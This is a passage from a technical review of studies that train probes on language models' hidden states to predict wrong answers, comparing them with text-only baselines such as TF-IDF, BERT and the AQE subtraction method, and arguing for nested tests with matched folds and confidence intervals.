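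AIME also exaggerates the fall in the linear probe's score as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The probe's average fell from 0.78 to 0.64, but about four-fifths of that fall came from AIME, where the model at high reasoning got only two problems wrong. On MATH, the probe's score barely changed. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude from the fall that reasoning makes success harder to predict from the hidden states. Better evidence for this comes from 2,975 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), where the probe's score fell from 0.79 to 0.69. TF-IDF's score on those problems also fell, from 0.69 to 0.63, so longer reasoning made the model's errors harder to predict from the text as well as from the hidden states.

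On code, TF-IDF comes close to the probe and beats it for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, though with 341 test problems, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. More surprisingly, this word-count method reaches 0.83 to 0.86 for three models after training on only 458 problems. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from several programming websites that differ in style and difficulty, so the wording probably shows where a problem came from and therefore how hard it is likely to be.

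TF-IDF was the strongest text classifier in these comparisons. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test a question embedding or a fine-tuned encoder as a predictor of errors, so their margins show how much the hidden states add to word counts, not to everything in the question. Their experiments on dividing questions among models did include a router based on learned embeddings, but it was a weak competitor because it sent 94% of MATH problems to the most expensive model.

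### A BERT baseline for chain-of-thought reasoning

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) use a stronger text representation. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to solve mathematics problems by *chain of thought* (writing out the reasoning before the answer) and tried to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would succeed. The problems came from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Cn-k12 (translated Chinese school exercises) and a collection of olympiad problems. For each model and dataset, they selected 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems so that the model had solved about half.

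Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, trained on the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The baseline was the same kind of network, trained on text embeddings from BERT, a language encoder from 2018. They call BERT a strong text classifier, but they appear to have used its embeddings without fine-tuning it. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Target model | Problems | BERT | Probe |
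|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cn-k12 | 66.2 | 69.1 |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Cn-k12 | 65.5 | 67.1 |

The probe beat BERT in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the hidden states hold information about the coming calculation that BERT cannot capture. But the baseline's score matters as much as the margin. For Mistral-7B, where guessing would be right half the time, BERT achieved 69% to 91% of the probe's gain over guessing.

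The smaller margins may also come partly from how they chose the layers. They trained a probe on each layer and reported the layers that did best on the test set, which favors the probe, as Kazei points out for a similar procedure. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so choosing among some 30 layers could by itself produce a margin of 1.6 points. Layer choice is less likely to explain the 7.3-point margin on olympiad problems.

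Another problem with the Llama-3.1-8B results on AQuA is that the test set was not evenly balanced. Afzal and colleagues balanced the data using GPT-4o mini's grades, but when people regraded the test set, they found that about 56% of the answers were right. Always predicting "right" would have beaten BERT's 53.5% and come within four points of the probe.

### A question classifier that scored near chance

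Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) found almost no signal in the question in an earlier study, *FACTCHECKMATE*. They trained probes to predict wrong answers before the model answered. To test whether the probes were only detecting hard questions, they also trained a classifier on the word embeddings of Llama-2-7B, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer. These vectors contain no information about how the model processes the question, so the classifier is in effect a text-only baseline. It was 52.3% accurate on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, whereas the probe was 72.9% accurate. They concluded that question difficulty did not contribute to the probe's accuracy.

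The test was too weak to support that conclusion. The classifier was a two-layer neural network whose input was the average of the token vectors, which discards word order. It had 4,096 input numbers but only 1,400 training questions. Medical terms make learning harder, because a tokenizer often splits a rare drug name into fragments that also occur in unrelated words. With only 300 test questions, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 47% to 58%. Cutting off the last few tokens of each question even raised the accuracy slightly, to around 55%, which suggests that differences of this size are noise.

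Balancing the classes does not necessarily reduce a text-only classifier to chance. Alnuhait and colleagues balanced the data so that about half the answers were right, which stops a classifier from scoring well by always predicting the more common label. But a question's topic can still be linked to its difficulty. If the model does well in anatomy and badly in pharmacology, a larger share of the anatomy answers will be right even in a balanced set. The data in *Knowing Before Saying* were also roughly balanced, and BERT still reached 65% to 69% on four of the six sets.

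The choice of questions probably matters more. The text classifier in *HARISSA* was also much weaker on medical exam questions than on mixed reasoning tasks. Questions from one professional exam resemble each other in style and intended level, so their wording gives few clues to which are hard. Later studies found more signal partly because they used mathematics, code or mixed collections, where difficulty varies widely and often shows in the wording. Some also had more training examples or better text representations.

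*FACTCHECKMATE* reports its highest scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, where the probe for Llama-2-7B reached 91.9%. Alnuhait and colleagues turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones and required an exact match with the reference answer. A model can seldom reproduce the exact wording of an option it has not seen, so a phrase such as "which of the following" may be enough to predict failure. They applied their question classifier only to MedMCQA, so it could not detect such a shortcut on MMLU.

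### Classifiers that also read the answer

Some text classifiers take the model's answer as well as the question. Their scores are not comparable with those of a question-only baseline, because the answer can contain signs of its own quality. When Alnuhait and colleagues added the answer's word embeddings to the question's, their classifier's score rose from 52.3% to 63.9%. In *Knowing Before Saying*, the BERT classifier's score for Mistral-7B on AQuA rose from 60.1% to 71.8% when its input included the full solution. In its wrong solutions, Mistral-7B often wrote that the answer options must contain a mistake, and BERT may have detected such remarks.

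Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, tested a series of classifiers that take both. They trained them on 30,000 questions that require combining several facts, together with the answers of Qwen3.5-9B. Their own detector, BEATRICE, combines hidden states, token probabilities and other internal signals over the question and the answer. On new questions from the same three datasets, the AUROCs were:

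| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.785 |
| TF-IDF with a small neural network | 0.790 |
| Fine-tuned e5-base encoder | 0.831 |
| BEATRICE | 0.839 |

Fine-tuning an encoder closed most of the gap between word counts and the internal signals. BEATRICE had a larger lead on datasets that were not in the training data. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to text classifiers learning links between an answer's form and its correctness that hold only within one dataset.

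Part of every score in the table comes from telling the three datasets apart. Qwen3.5-9B answered 14% of the test questions correctly in one dataset and about 37% in each of the other two. A predictor given only the dataset each question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.63.

Comparing internal signals with TF-IDF alone can greatly overstate what those signals add. Here, their margin was 0.054 over TF-IDF with logistic regression but 0.008 over the fine-tuned encoder. These results do not show how much of the encoder's 0.831 came from the question.

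### Difficulty shared by many models

A text classifier can predict an error because the question is hard for nearly every model or because this model in particular gets that kind of question wrong. Martínez-Plumed, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues (2022), in *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, similarly ask whether a model failed because the item was hard or for some other reason. They estimate difficulty with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that infers each question's difficulty from the results of many test-takers.

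In its simplest form, item response theory gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a right answer at 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))). The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The formula has no term for a model that is unusually good or bad at one kind of question, so b captures only the difficulty that models share. A text classifier trained on one model's labels can learn this shared difficulty and also the model's regular weaknesses, such as geometry. It is much less able to learn whether the model has stored a particular fact.

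In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) measured how well a question's text predicts the difficulty that language models share. They estimated the difficulty of questions in three datasets from the results of 3,811 to 5,000 language models, then trained several predictors on the text. The table gives R², the share of the variation in difficulty that a predictor explains. A predictor with an R² of 0 does no better than always predicting the average, and one with a negative R² does worse.

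| Predictor | GSM8K (arithmetic) | BBH (logic) | WinoGrande (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Frozen Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Written hypotheses | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

The fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder clearly beats both frozen representations on arithmetic and logic, although it is much smaller than the models that produce them. On GSM8K, a probe baseline that used only a frozen embedding would miss almost half of the shared difficulty that RoBERTa can predict.

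The method in the last row shows a language model sets of hard and easy questions and asks it to write statements describing what distinguishes them. A second language model then checks which statements apply to each question, and a linear regression predicts difficulty from the results. One statement for GSM8K is that the problem needs several steps, with later steps using the results of earlier ones. It applied to 51% of the test problems, which were 1.5 units harder on average than the rest. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, making the problem 1.5 units harder would lower that chance to 18%.

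Another statement, that the reference answer is wrong, applied to 1% of the problems, which were 3.7 units harder. Nobody can check this from the question alone, so the method is not strictly a text-only baseline. Still, when Cui and colleagues added the written hypotheses to the RoBERTa predictor's inputs, its R² on GSM8K rose from 0.36 to 0.47, which suggests that even a fine-tuned encoder misses a good deal.

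They also edited questions to test whether the hypotheses described causes of difficulty. For example, they added a fourth kind of clothing to a shopping problem that had three. Edits meant to make GSM8K problems harder lowered average accuracy by 15 percentage points, and accuracy fell for 14 of 17 models. The other three had solved fewer than 15% of the original problems. Edits meant to make problems easier raised average accuracy by 32 percentage points, and accuracy rose for 16 of the 17 models. Much of what makes these problems hard is therefore in the text and affects most models in the same way.

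A question can contain information about its difficulty that text classifiers fail to pick up. On WinoGrande, where models must work out what a gap in a sentence refers to, no predictor explained more than about 10% of the variation in difficulty, even with the written hypotheses as additional inputs. Yet when people judged which of two questions was harder, they agreed with the estimated difficulties 73% of the time. Cui and colleagues calculate that this corresponds to an R² of about 0.45, or about 45% of the variation.

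Conversely, a signal from inside a model can partly reflect how hard a problem is for other models. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined a problem's difficulty as the share of a group of language models that got it wrong. They left out the model under study so that its own errors could not affect the measure. They measured that model's uncertainty by rewording each problem seven ways and counting how often its answers disagreed. On two sets of competition problems, this uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.56 with the other models' error rate. Even among problems that the model had solved, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.55.

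One of the main claims of Lugoloobi and colleagues is that GPT-OSS-20B represents its own kind of difficulty. Their evidence is that their probe predicted the model's failures on AMC problems better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did. But the same result could occur if difficulty were similar across language models and different for people. On problems from the same collection, Bao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.54 between the difficulty for students and the error rate of eight language models. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the probe with other language models' error rates on the same problems.

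## Subtracting the text-only score from the probe's score

When a probe and a text classifier predict the same model's errors on the same questions, one can subtract the classifier's score from the probe's. Seo and colleagues made this subtraction a formal measure, calling the classifier's score the *Approximate Question-side Effect* (AQE) and treating the remainder as the model's self-awareness.

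### How AQE works

The target model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Seo and colleagues grade its answers to factual questions and train a probe on its hidden state at the point where the answer begins. The probe is a small neural network that reduces the hidden state's 4,096 numbers to 100, then to 30, then to one prediction. They choose which layer to probe using separate validation data, so the choice does not inflate the probe's test score.

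They then train a second network of the same design on a different input. A small text encoder, sBERT, turns each question into an embedding, and the network learns to predict from it whether Llama answered correctly. This network's score is the AQE. If A is the score (AUROC or accuracy), s is Llama's hidden state, s′ is the sBERT embedding, and φ and φ′ are the two trained networks, then:

A(model side) ≈ A(φ(s)) − A(φ′(s′))

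AUROCs here are on a 100-point scale, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ordering scores 100. On ParaRel, a set of factual prompts in 31 domains, the probe scored 88.76 and the text-only score (AQE) was 82.61. Subtracting the AQE leaves 6.15 points for the model side.

To derive the formula, they split the hidden state into a question-side part, s_Q, which includes the question's subject and form, and a model-side part, s_M, which includes whether the model has stored the answer. They assume that the probe's score is the sum of what the two parts would score alone:

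A(φ(s_Q, s_M)) ≈ A(φ(s_Q)) + A(φ(s_M))

AUROCs are not additive. A useless predictor scores 50, so two useless predictors would sum to a perfect 100. Counting only the points above 50 fixes that case, but two predictors that each score 80 would then sum to 110, above the maximum of 100.

The remainder is better understood as a *marginal contribution*, a term Seo and colleagues also use. This is the score with question-side and model-side information minus the score with question-side information alone. They present it as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. A full Shapley value would average the gain from adding model-side information to question-side information and the gain from adding it to guessing. AQE uses only the first gain, so it counts any information that both sides share as question-side.

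The formula also requires sBERT to capture all the question-side information that the probe uses, because it counts whatever sBERT misses as self-awareness. Seo and colleagues defend this assumption for simple properties such as a question's domain, but it is less plausible for difficulty. Frozen representations missed much of the difficulty information in the arithmetic problems that Cui and colleagues studied. Seo and colleagues expect difficulty to matter little within a dataset, because its questions tend to be about equally complex. But two equally simple questions can differ greatly in difficulty if one is about a famous person and the other is about an obscure one.

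Finally, the subtraction assumes that sBERT holds almost no factual knowledge, since otherwise its embeddings could reflect which facts are widely known. Seo and colleagues infer this from its size, 22.7 million parameters. They don't name the version they used, but the size matches the one PromptLayer gives for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Hugging Face lists TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions with answers, among that model's training data. A model this small can't have memorised many of the answers, but it may have learned which names and subjects people often ask about. The assumption is harder to defend for larger encoders, which hold far more knowledge.

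### Shortcuts in the datasets

AQE is high when an obvious feature of the question correlates with whether the model answers correctly. Seo and colleagues call such features shortcuts and describe three main ones.

Some datasets have incomplete lists of accepted answers. One ParaRel question is about the field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is physics, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If Llama answers "mathematics", the grader marks a correct answer wrong. Many people worked in several fields, so a classifier may learn to predict "wrong" for every question about a person's field, in which case it is predicting a flaw in the grading. Mintaka, a set of general-knowledge questions, reduces the problem by adding conditions that leave only one answer, such as the film school a director attended.

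A question's domain is another shortcut. In ParaRel, Llama's accuracy within a domain tends to be close to 0 or 1, so recognising the domain is often enough to predict the label. At least some of these domains, such as "field of work", are relations like those in PopQA, which were also strong predictors. Seo and colleagues object that such a prediction is too coarse. A model that is weak in history may still know a lot about Abraham Lincoln, but a classifier that has learned only that the model is weak in history will predict that it gets questions about him wrong.

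Seo and colleagues also write that AQE involves no information about the target model. But its classifier is trained on the model's correctness labels, so it can learn which subjects the model is weak in.

The type of question matters because a model that guesses is right half the time on yes/no questions but nearly always wrong on open ones. Llama answered 73% of Mintaka's yes/no questions correctly, compared with 55% of those asking for an entity and 40% of those asking for a number.

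Seo and colleagues also mention questions whose answers change over time, such as "How old is Barack Obama?", and expect that other shortcuts remain undiscovered. AQE is meant to measure the total effect of all these shortcuts without requiring a list of them.

For Llama-3-8B, the AQEs were:

| Questions | AQE (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| ParaRel | 82.61 |
| HotpotQA (facts that need combining) | 70.14 |
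| Explain (requests to explain an entity) | 69.40 |
| HaluEval (a hallucination benchmark) | 68.37 |
| SimpleQuestions (single facts) | 68.13 |
| Mintaka | 66.67 |

Earlier papers reported probe scores above 80 on datasets like these. A score of 80 is only about 10 points higher than most of the text-only baselines.

The ranking would be different if measured by accuracy. SimpleQuestions would have the highest AQE, 82.36, but always predicting "wrong" would score about 80 there because Llama got about four-fifths of the questions wrong.

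### Two wrong baselines

Seo and colleagues next tried to remove the shortcuts. To control for question type, they dropped yes/no and numerical questions from Mintaka and either/or questions from HotpotQA. To control for domain, they trained the classifiers on some domains and tested them on others. In Mintaka, for example, they trained on books, films, music and sports, and tested on history, politics, geography and video games.

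AQE fell in every dataset but stayed above 50, so some question-side information remained. The probes' scores also fell, but usually by less. The researchers conclude that the probes make more use of model-side information when there are fewer shortcuts.

Two of the margins behind this conclusion seem to use the wrong baseline. For the original Mintaka questions, Seo and colleagues report a probe score of 77.09, an AQE of 66.67 and a margin of 8.54, but the two scores differ by 10.42. A margin of 8.54 implies a baseline of 68.55, which is the AQE for HaluEval measured by accuracy, so they probably subtracted a value from the wrong dataset and statistic. The error exaggerates how much the margin grew once they controlled for type.

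For the original HotpotQA questions, the paper gives an AQE of 70.14 in one table and 68.37 in another. The lower figure matches HaluEval's AUROC, and the accuracy printed with it is also HaluEval's, so 70.14 is probably correct. If so, the probe's margin is 10.44, not the printed 12.21, and the error makes the growth in the margin look smaller than it is.

### Whether the model-side part grows

The table uses the corrected margins. The shares of gap closed do not appear in the paper, but follow from its printed scores.

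| Questions | AQE | Probe | Margin | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 82.61 | 88.76 | 6.15 | 35% |
| ParaRel, new domains | 57.55 | 70.34 | 12.79 | 30% |
| HotpotQA | 70.14 | 80.58 | 10.44 | 35% |
| HotpotQA, type controlled | 55.37 | 73.17 | 17.80 | 40% |
| Mintaka | 66.67 | 77.09 | 10.42 | 31% |
| Mintaka, type controlled | 64.06 | 75.70 | 11.64 | 32% |
| Mintaka, type controlled, new domains | 61.62 | 72.79 | 11.17 | 29% |
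| Explain | 69.40 | 84.68 | 15.28 | 50% |
| Explain, new domains | 61.89 | 68.55 | 6.66 | 17% |

On ParaRel, the margin doubles, but the share of the gap closed falls. The probe gained about a third of the 17.39 points left by the original baseline, and slightly less than a third of the 42.45 points available with new domains. On Mintaka, both statistics barely change. On Explain, the margin falls by more than half and the share by almost two-thirds, although Seo and colleagues describe it as following similar trends.

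The results for the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct are inconclusive. By the same calculation, its share rises from 28% to 33% on ParaRel, where the smaller model's share falls, but drops from 50% to 21% on Explain.

HotpotQA supports the claim best, since both statistics rise, but the text-only baseline after type control is doubtful. Seo and colleagues report that this text classifier had an AUROC of 55.37 and an accuracy of 76.03%, on questions that Llama got wrong 70.87% of the time. Always predicting "wrong" would be 70.87% accurate, so to reach 76.03% the classifier must identify at least 18% of the correctly answered questions. Even if it ordered all the other questions at random, its AUROC would be about 59. Either one of the reported figures is wrong or the classifier ordered the other questions worse than chance. If the true AUROC is higher than reported, the probe's AUROC margin of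 17.80 is too large. Measured by accuracy, the probe's margin on HotpotQA shrinks after type control, from 2.99 points to 0.28.

Under domain control, the new test questions still come from several domains, some easier for the model than others, but the classifiers have no labels from those domains to learn from. Some of the drop in both scores therefore comes from applying what they learned to unfamiliar subjects.

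### Why a weaker baseline leaves a larger margin

Even with the right baselines, a margin can grow without any change in the model-side signal. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, studied the same effect in medical prediction. In thousands of simulated settings, they added a risk factor of fixed strength to prediction models of varying quality. The AUROC rose less when the original model was better, even when the new factor was independent of the factors already in the model.

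The same pattern appeared in records of 8,635 patients with heart failure. Adding a doctor's note that the patient was frail raised the AUROC for predicting death within 30 days by 0.5 points when the original model used only age (63.6 to 64.1), but by only 0.1 points when it used a full risk score (75.3 to 75.4). Some of that difference may reflect overlap between frailty and the items in the risk score, which could be ruled out in the simulations but not in the patient records.

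A rough calculation suggests how much this effect could matter for ParaRel. Suppose that the question-side and model-side signals are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread for right and wrong answers. An AUROC then corresponds to a distance d between the average for right answers and the average for wrong ones, in standard deviations:

AUROC = 100 × Φ(d / √2)

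Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When independent signals are combined optimally, their squared distances add, so the probe's d² equals the text classifier's d² plus the model-side signal's d².

On the original ParaRel questions, d is 1.33 for the text classifier and 1.72 for the probe. That leaves √(1.72² − 1.33²), or about 1.09, for the model side, which would have an AUROC of 78 by itself. On questions from new domains, d is 0.27 for the text classifier and 0.76 for the probe, which leaves 0.71 for the model side and an AUROC of 69. On these assumptions, the model-side signal became weaker while the probe's AUROC margin over the text classifier doubled.

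The same calculation gives a fall from 75 to 73 on HotpotQA, from 73 to 70 on Mintaka with both controls, and from 81 to 65 on Explain. These figures are only illustrative, because real signals are unlikely to be independent or exactly normal. But they show that a weaker model-side signal could produce the larger margins that Seo and colleagues interpret as greater use of that signal.

Their own confidence scores give mixed evidence of growth. They instructed Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. They regard this average as mostly model-side information, because a single number can carry little information about the question. When they controlled only for type, its AUROC for the smaller Llama went from 72.13 to 72.01 on Mintaka and from 77.70 to 73.81 on HotpotQA. Question-side information may still explain the fall on HotpotQA, since a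 question that offers two answers leaves few plausible first words. On new domains, the AUROC rose from 69.23 to 73.12 on ParaRel and from 72.01 to 75.51 on Mintaka, but barely changed on Explain (62.90 to 62.28). The model-side signal in ParaRel and Mintaka may therefore have been no weaker on the new domains, and the probe may have picked up less of it because it had not been trained on those subjects.

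### Equal scores, different information

Subtraction has a more basic flaw, which a better baseline would not cure. Suppose a model answers four questions, two right and two wrong. A text classifier and two probes give them these scores:

| | Text classifier | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First right answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second right answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
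| Second wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each predictor orders two pairs correctly and ties on the other two, so all three have an AUROC of 75 and each probe's margin over the text classifier is zero.

Adding the text classifier's scores to probe A's doesn't change the order of the questions, so the AUROC is still 75 and probe A is redundant. Adding them to probe B's gives both right answers a score of 1 and both wrong answers a score of 0. The AUROC is then 100, because probe B supplies the information the text classifier lacks.

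The margin can be negative for a probe that adds useful information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) calls the subtraction method *baselined probing* and gives an example from grammar. Most words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a predictor that sees only the word does well. A representation that held the part of speech only for ambiguous words would score much worse overall, although it would identify the part of speech where the word alone doesn't determine it.

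Probes do not extract everything a model has computed. When Seo and colleagues gave the Mintaka probe 30 of Llama's next-token probabilities along with the hidden state, its AUROC rose from 77.09 to 79.10, even though Llama computes those probabilities from its own final hidden state. The probe may also miss some of what sBERT captures about the question. This weakens one possible defence of AQE, which is that the hidden state should already contain everything in the sBERT embedding because Llama computed it from the whole question. If the probe used all of that information, its score would be the score for both inputs together, and its margin over the text-only score would be what the hidden state adds.

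Changing the unit of measurement would not solve the problem either. Hewitt and colleagues show that if one scores the predictors by their average log probability for the correct label, the subtraction compares two amounts of *usable information*, meaning information that a given type of classifier can extract, measured in bits rather than AUROC points. But if two sources each contain half a bit about the label, the difference is zero whether or not they contain the same information.

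Medical statisticians make the same distinction when they evaluate a new test. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) compares the established predictors with the established predictors plus the new one, rather than comparing the old predictors with the new one alone. For error prediction, that means training a classifier on the question embedding and the hidden state together.

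## Adding hidden states to a text baseline

Comparing a text classifier with one trained on both the text and the hidden state is called a *nested* test, because the second classifier has all the inputs of the first.

Hewitt and colleagues proposed it for probes. They join the baseline's numbers and the hidden state's numbers into one long list. For the baseline classifier, they fill the hidden state's place with zeros. If the score is the average log probability of the correct label, the difference between the two classifiers estimates

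I(h → y | b) = H(y | b) − H(y | b, h)

Here y is the label, b is the baseline's input, h is the hidden state, and H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains after a given type of classifier has used the inputs after the bar.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran a nested test on computer security questions, using AUROC. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a made-up number. The other task was multiple choice. The baseline was not text-only, since it also used the model's answer and token probabilities, and the hidden states came from the answer. But the results show how far a nested gain can differ from a subtraction:

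| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Subtraction | Nested gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | −0.0451 | +0.0016 |
| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | −0.0564 | +0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | +0.0094 | +0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | +0.0451 | +0.0596 |

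On catalogue numbers, the hidden states perform worse than the text baseline, but adding them to it improves the predictions slightly. There was almost no room for improvement because, for Qwen, the number in the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

The gain from adding hidden states to a text baseline still depends on how strong the baseline is. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, but the baseline had only the text of the option Llama chose. Adding the full response to the baseline raised its score to 0.7689 and barely changed the combined score, so the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. About a third of the original gain had come from text that the baseline lacked.

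The test questions are only a sample, so the gain needs a confidence interval. Li and colleagues use a *paired bootstrap*. They draw test questions at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then score both classifiers on it and record the difference. They repeat this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. A draw with many easily predicted questions raises both scores, so much of the sampling noise cancels in the difference. When a question has several answers, they draw all of them together, because answers to the same question tend to be all right or all wrong.

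*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. It predicted whether changing an irrelevant number in a physics problem, such as the laboratory's floor area, would lower Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in the right answer, rather than whether the model would make an error. A probe scored 0.760 and TF-IDF 0.651, a margin of 0.11. In a nested test, adding hidden states to nine simple measurements, such as prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its next token, raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for this gain of 0.067 is −0.001 to 0.137, which just includes zero.

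### What a gain means

Even a clear gain from adding the hidden state shows only that it makes the prediction easier for a given type of classifier. The hidden state may not hold any information missing from the question. The model computes the hidden state at the last prompt token from the prompt alone, so a powerful enough classifier could in principle get the same information from the text. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to an encrypted document, which holds the same information as the original but is far less useful without the key. The prediction could become easier because the hidden state reflects what the target model has stored about Hungerford, or because a large language model represents the question better than a word count does.

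Gains on different datasets are also hard to compare, because there may be more to predict in one than in another. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, divides the nested gain by the *headroom*, the difference between what simple inputs can predict and what the full input can. In one test, small transformers combined the results of several noisy studies. When the noise increased, the nested gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The hidden states supplied about 95% of the headroom both times, so the smaller gain was not evidence that they had deteriorated. In error prediction, the upper limit on what can be predicted is usually unknown, so a smaller gain on a new dataset may mean only that there was less to predict.

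### Matching the two classifiers

The two classifiers need the same labels, folds (divisions into training and test questions), amount of training data and tuning effort.

Small changes to the labels can greatly affect how a probe compares with a text baseline. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared a probe with DeBERTa, a fine-tuned text encoder, on the opening words of a model's answers. Their AUROCs were similar, at 0.758 for the probe and 0.770 for DeBERTa. When the model gave more than one final answer, these labels were based on the last. Using the first instead changed 77 of 1,745 labels, but the probe then scored 0.777 and DeBERTa 0.523. The relabelled test set had only 29 wrong answers, so a few of them could change a score substantially.

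Folds should keep related questions together, or a classifier can score well by recognising near-copies of its training questions. Kazei built a benchmark, ConfabQA, from templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?", and questions from one template can appear in both the training and test sets. Kazei expects this overlap to help the text baselines at least as much as the probe.

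A probe can still have an advantage over a word-count classifier when both are trained on the same amount of data. The classifier has to learn a weight for every word from the labels, while the probe starts from a representation that the model learned from a vast amount of text. Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 examples were enough for solid performance, but a word-count classifier is unlikely to learn much from so few. Reporting scores at several training sizes would show whether the baseline is still improving.

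To tune every input equally, Li and colleagues choose the penalty on large weights from the same four values for each, using only the training folds. They also fix the layer in advance, at 70% of the model's depth, so that the hidden states gain no advantage from picking the best of many layers. Mishra and colleagues report the best of 28 layers and acknowledge that their intervals do not account for this choice. Kazei measured the advantage of picking the best layer by shuffling the labels, so that no signal remained, and then picking the best layer. The probe still beat the text baseline by 0.6 percentage points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in 5% of shuffles. The advantage is probably larger on small sets of questions, where scores vary more between layers.

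A nested test can also fail because of how it combines the inputs. Kirin at first used principal component analysis (PCA) to compress 24,576 numbers from the hidden states together with a few other features. The other features kept almost no weight, so the combined classifier scored the same as the hidden states alone, and the nested gain was just the hidden-state score minus the baseline score. Kirin later compressed only the hidden states and added the other features afterwards.

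### Four baselines on ConfabQA

Kazei's own comparison is a subtraction, not a nested test. It uses the strongest of four baselines, all logistic regressions:

- TF-IDF on single words and pairs of adjacent words
- simple numerical features, including the question's length, any year it mentions, and its numbers of capitalised words, digits and commas
- those features plus the question's domain (science, history, culture or cinema)
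- all of these plus its category (well-known, obscure, or later than the model's training data)

The fourth baseline has more than the text, because the category records how hard the benchmark's author expected the question to be.

ConfabQA's 784 questions include obscure older facts because a classifier could predict errors by looking for recent years if all the questions about the past were easy. These facts, such as who won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor, were probably in the training data, but a small model is likely to get them wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about recent events.

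The table gives accuracies in percent for Qwen3-1.7B. "Majority" means always predicting the more common outcome.

| Prediction | Majority | TF-IDF | Numerical | + domain | + category | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, older facts | 52.7 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
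| Correct or not, obscure facts | 66.7 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |

Across all questions, the probe beats the majority guess by 12.4 points, and the strongest baseline beats it by 10. The 2.4-point difference is smaller than the probe's standard deviation across folds, which is 3.1 points.

On obscure facts, a few features such as length and capital letters beat the probe. The templates may explain this, because a question's length and capital letters can indicate which template it came from, and therefore whether it asks about, say, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. But the margin of −2.5 is only about four of the 153 questions. When Kazei drew 30 random subsets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the average margin on obscure facts was +1.0, with a range from −2.1 to +6.9. On all questions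 it was +4.3, and every subset had a positive margin. Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states may therefore add something, but ConfabQA does not show that they help to predict which questions about obscure facts the model will answer correctly.

### Llama's large margin

The results for another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, are very different. Kazei repeated the comparison on PopQA and TriviaQA, again with balanced subsets. These are the average margins in percentage points, with the lowest and highest of the 30 subsets:

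| Target model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 (2.1 to 6.5) | +9.6 (5.1 to 13.8) |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.8 (2.3 to 11.6) | not tested |
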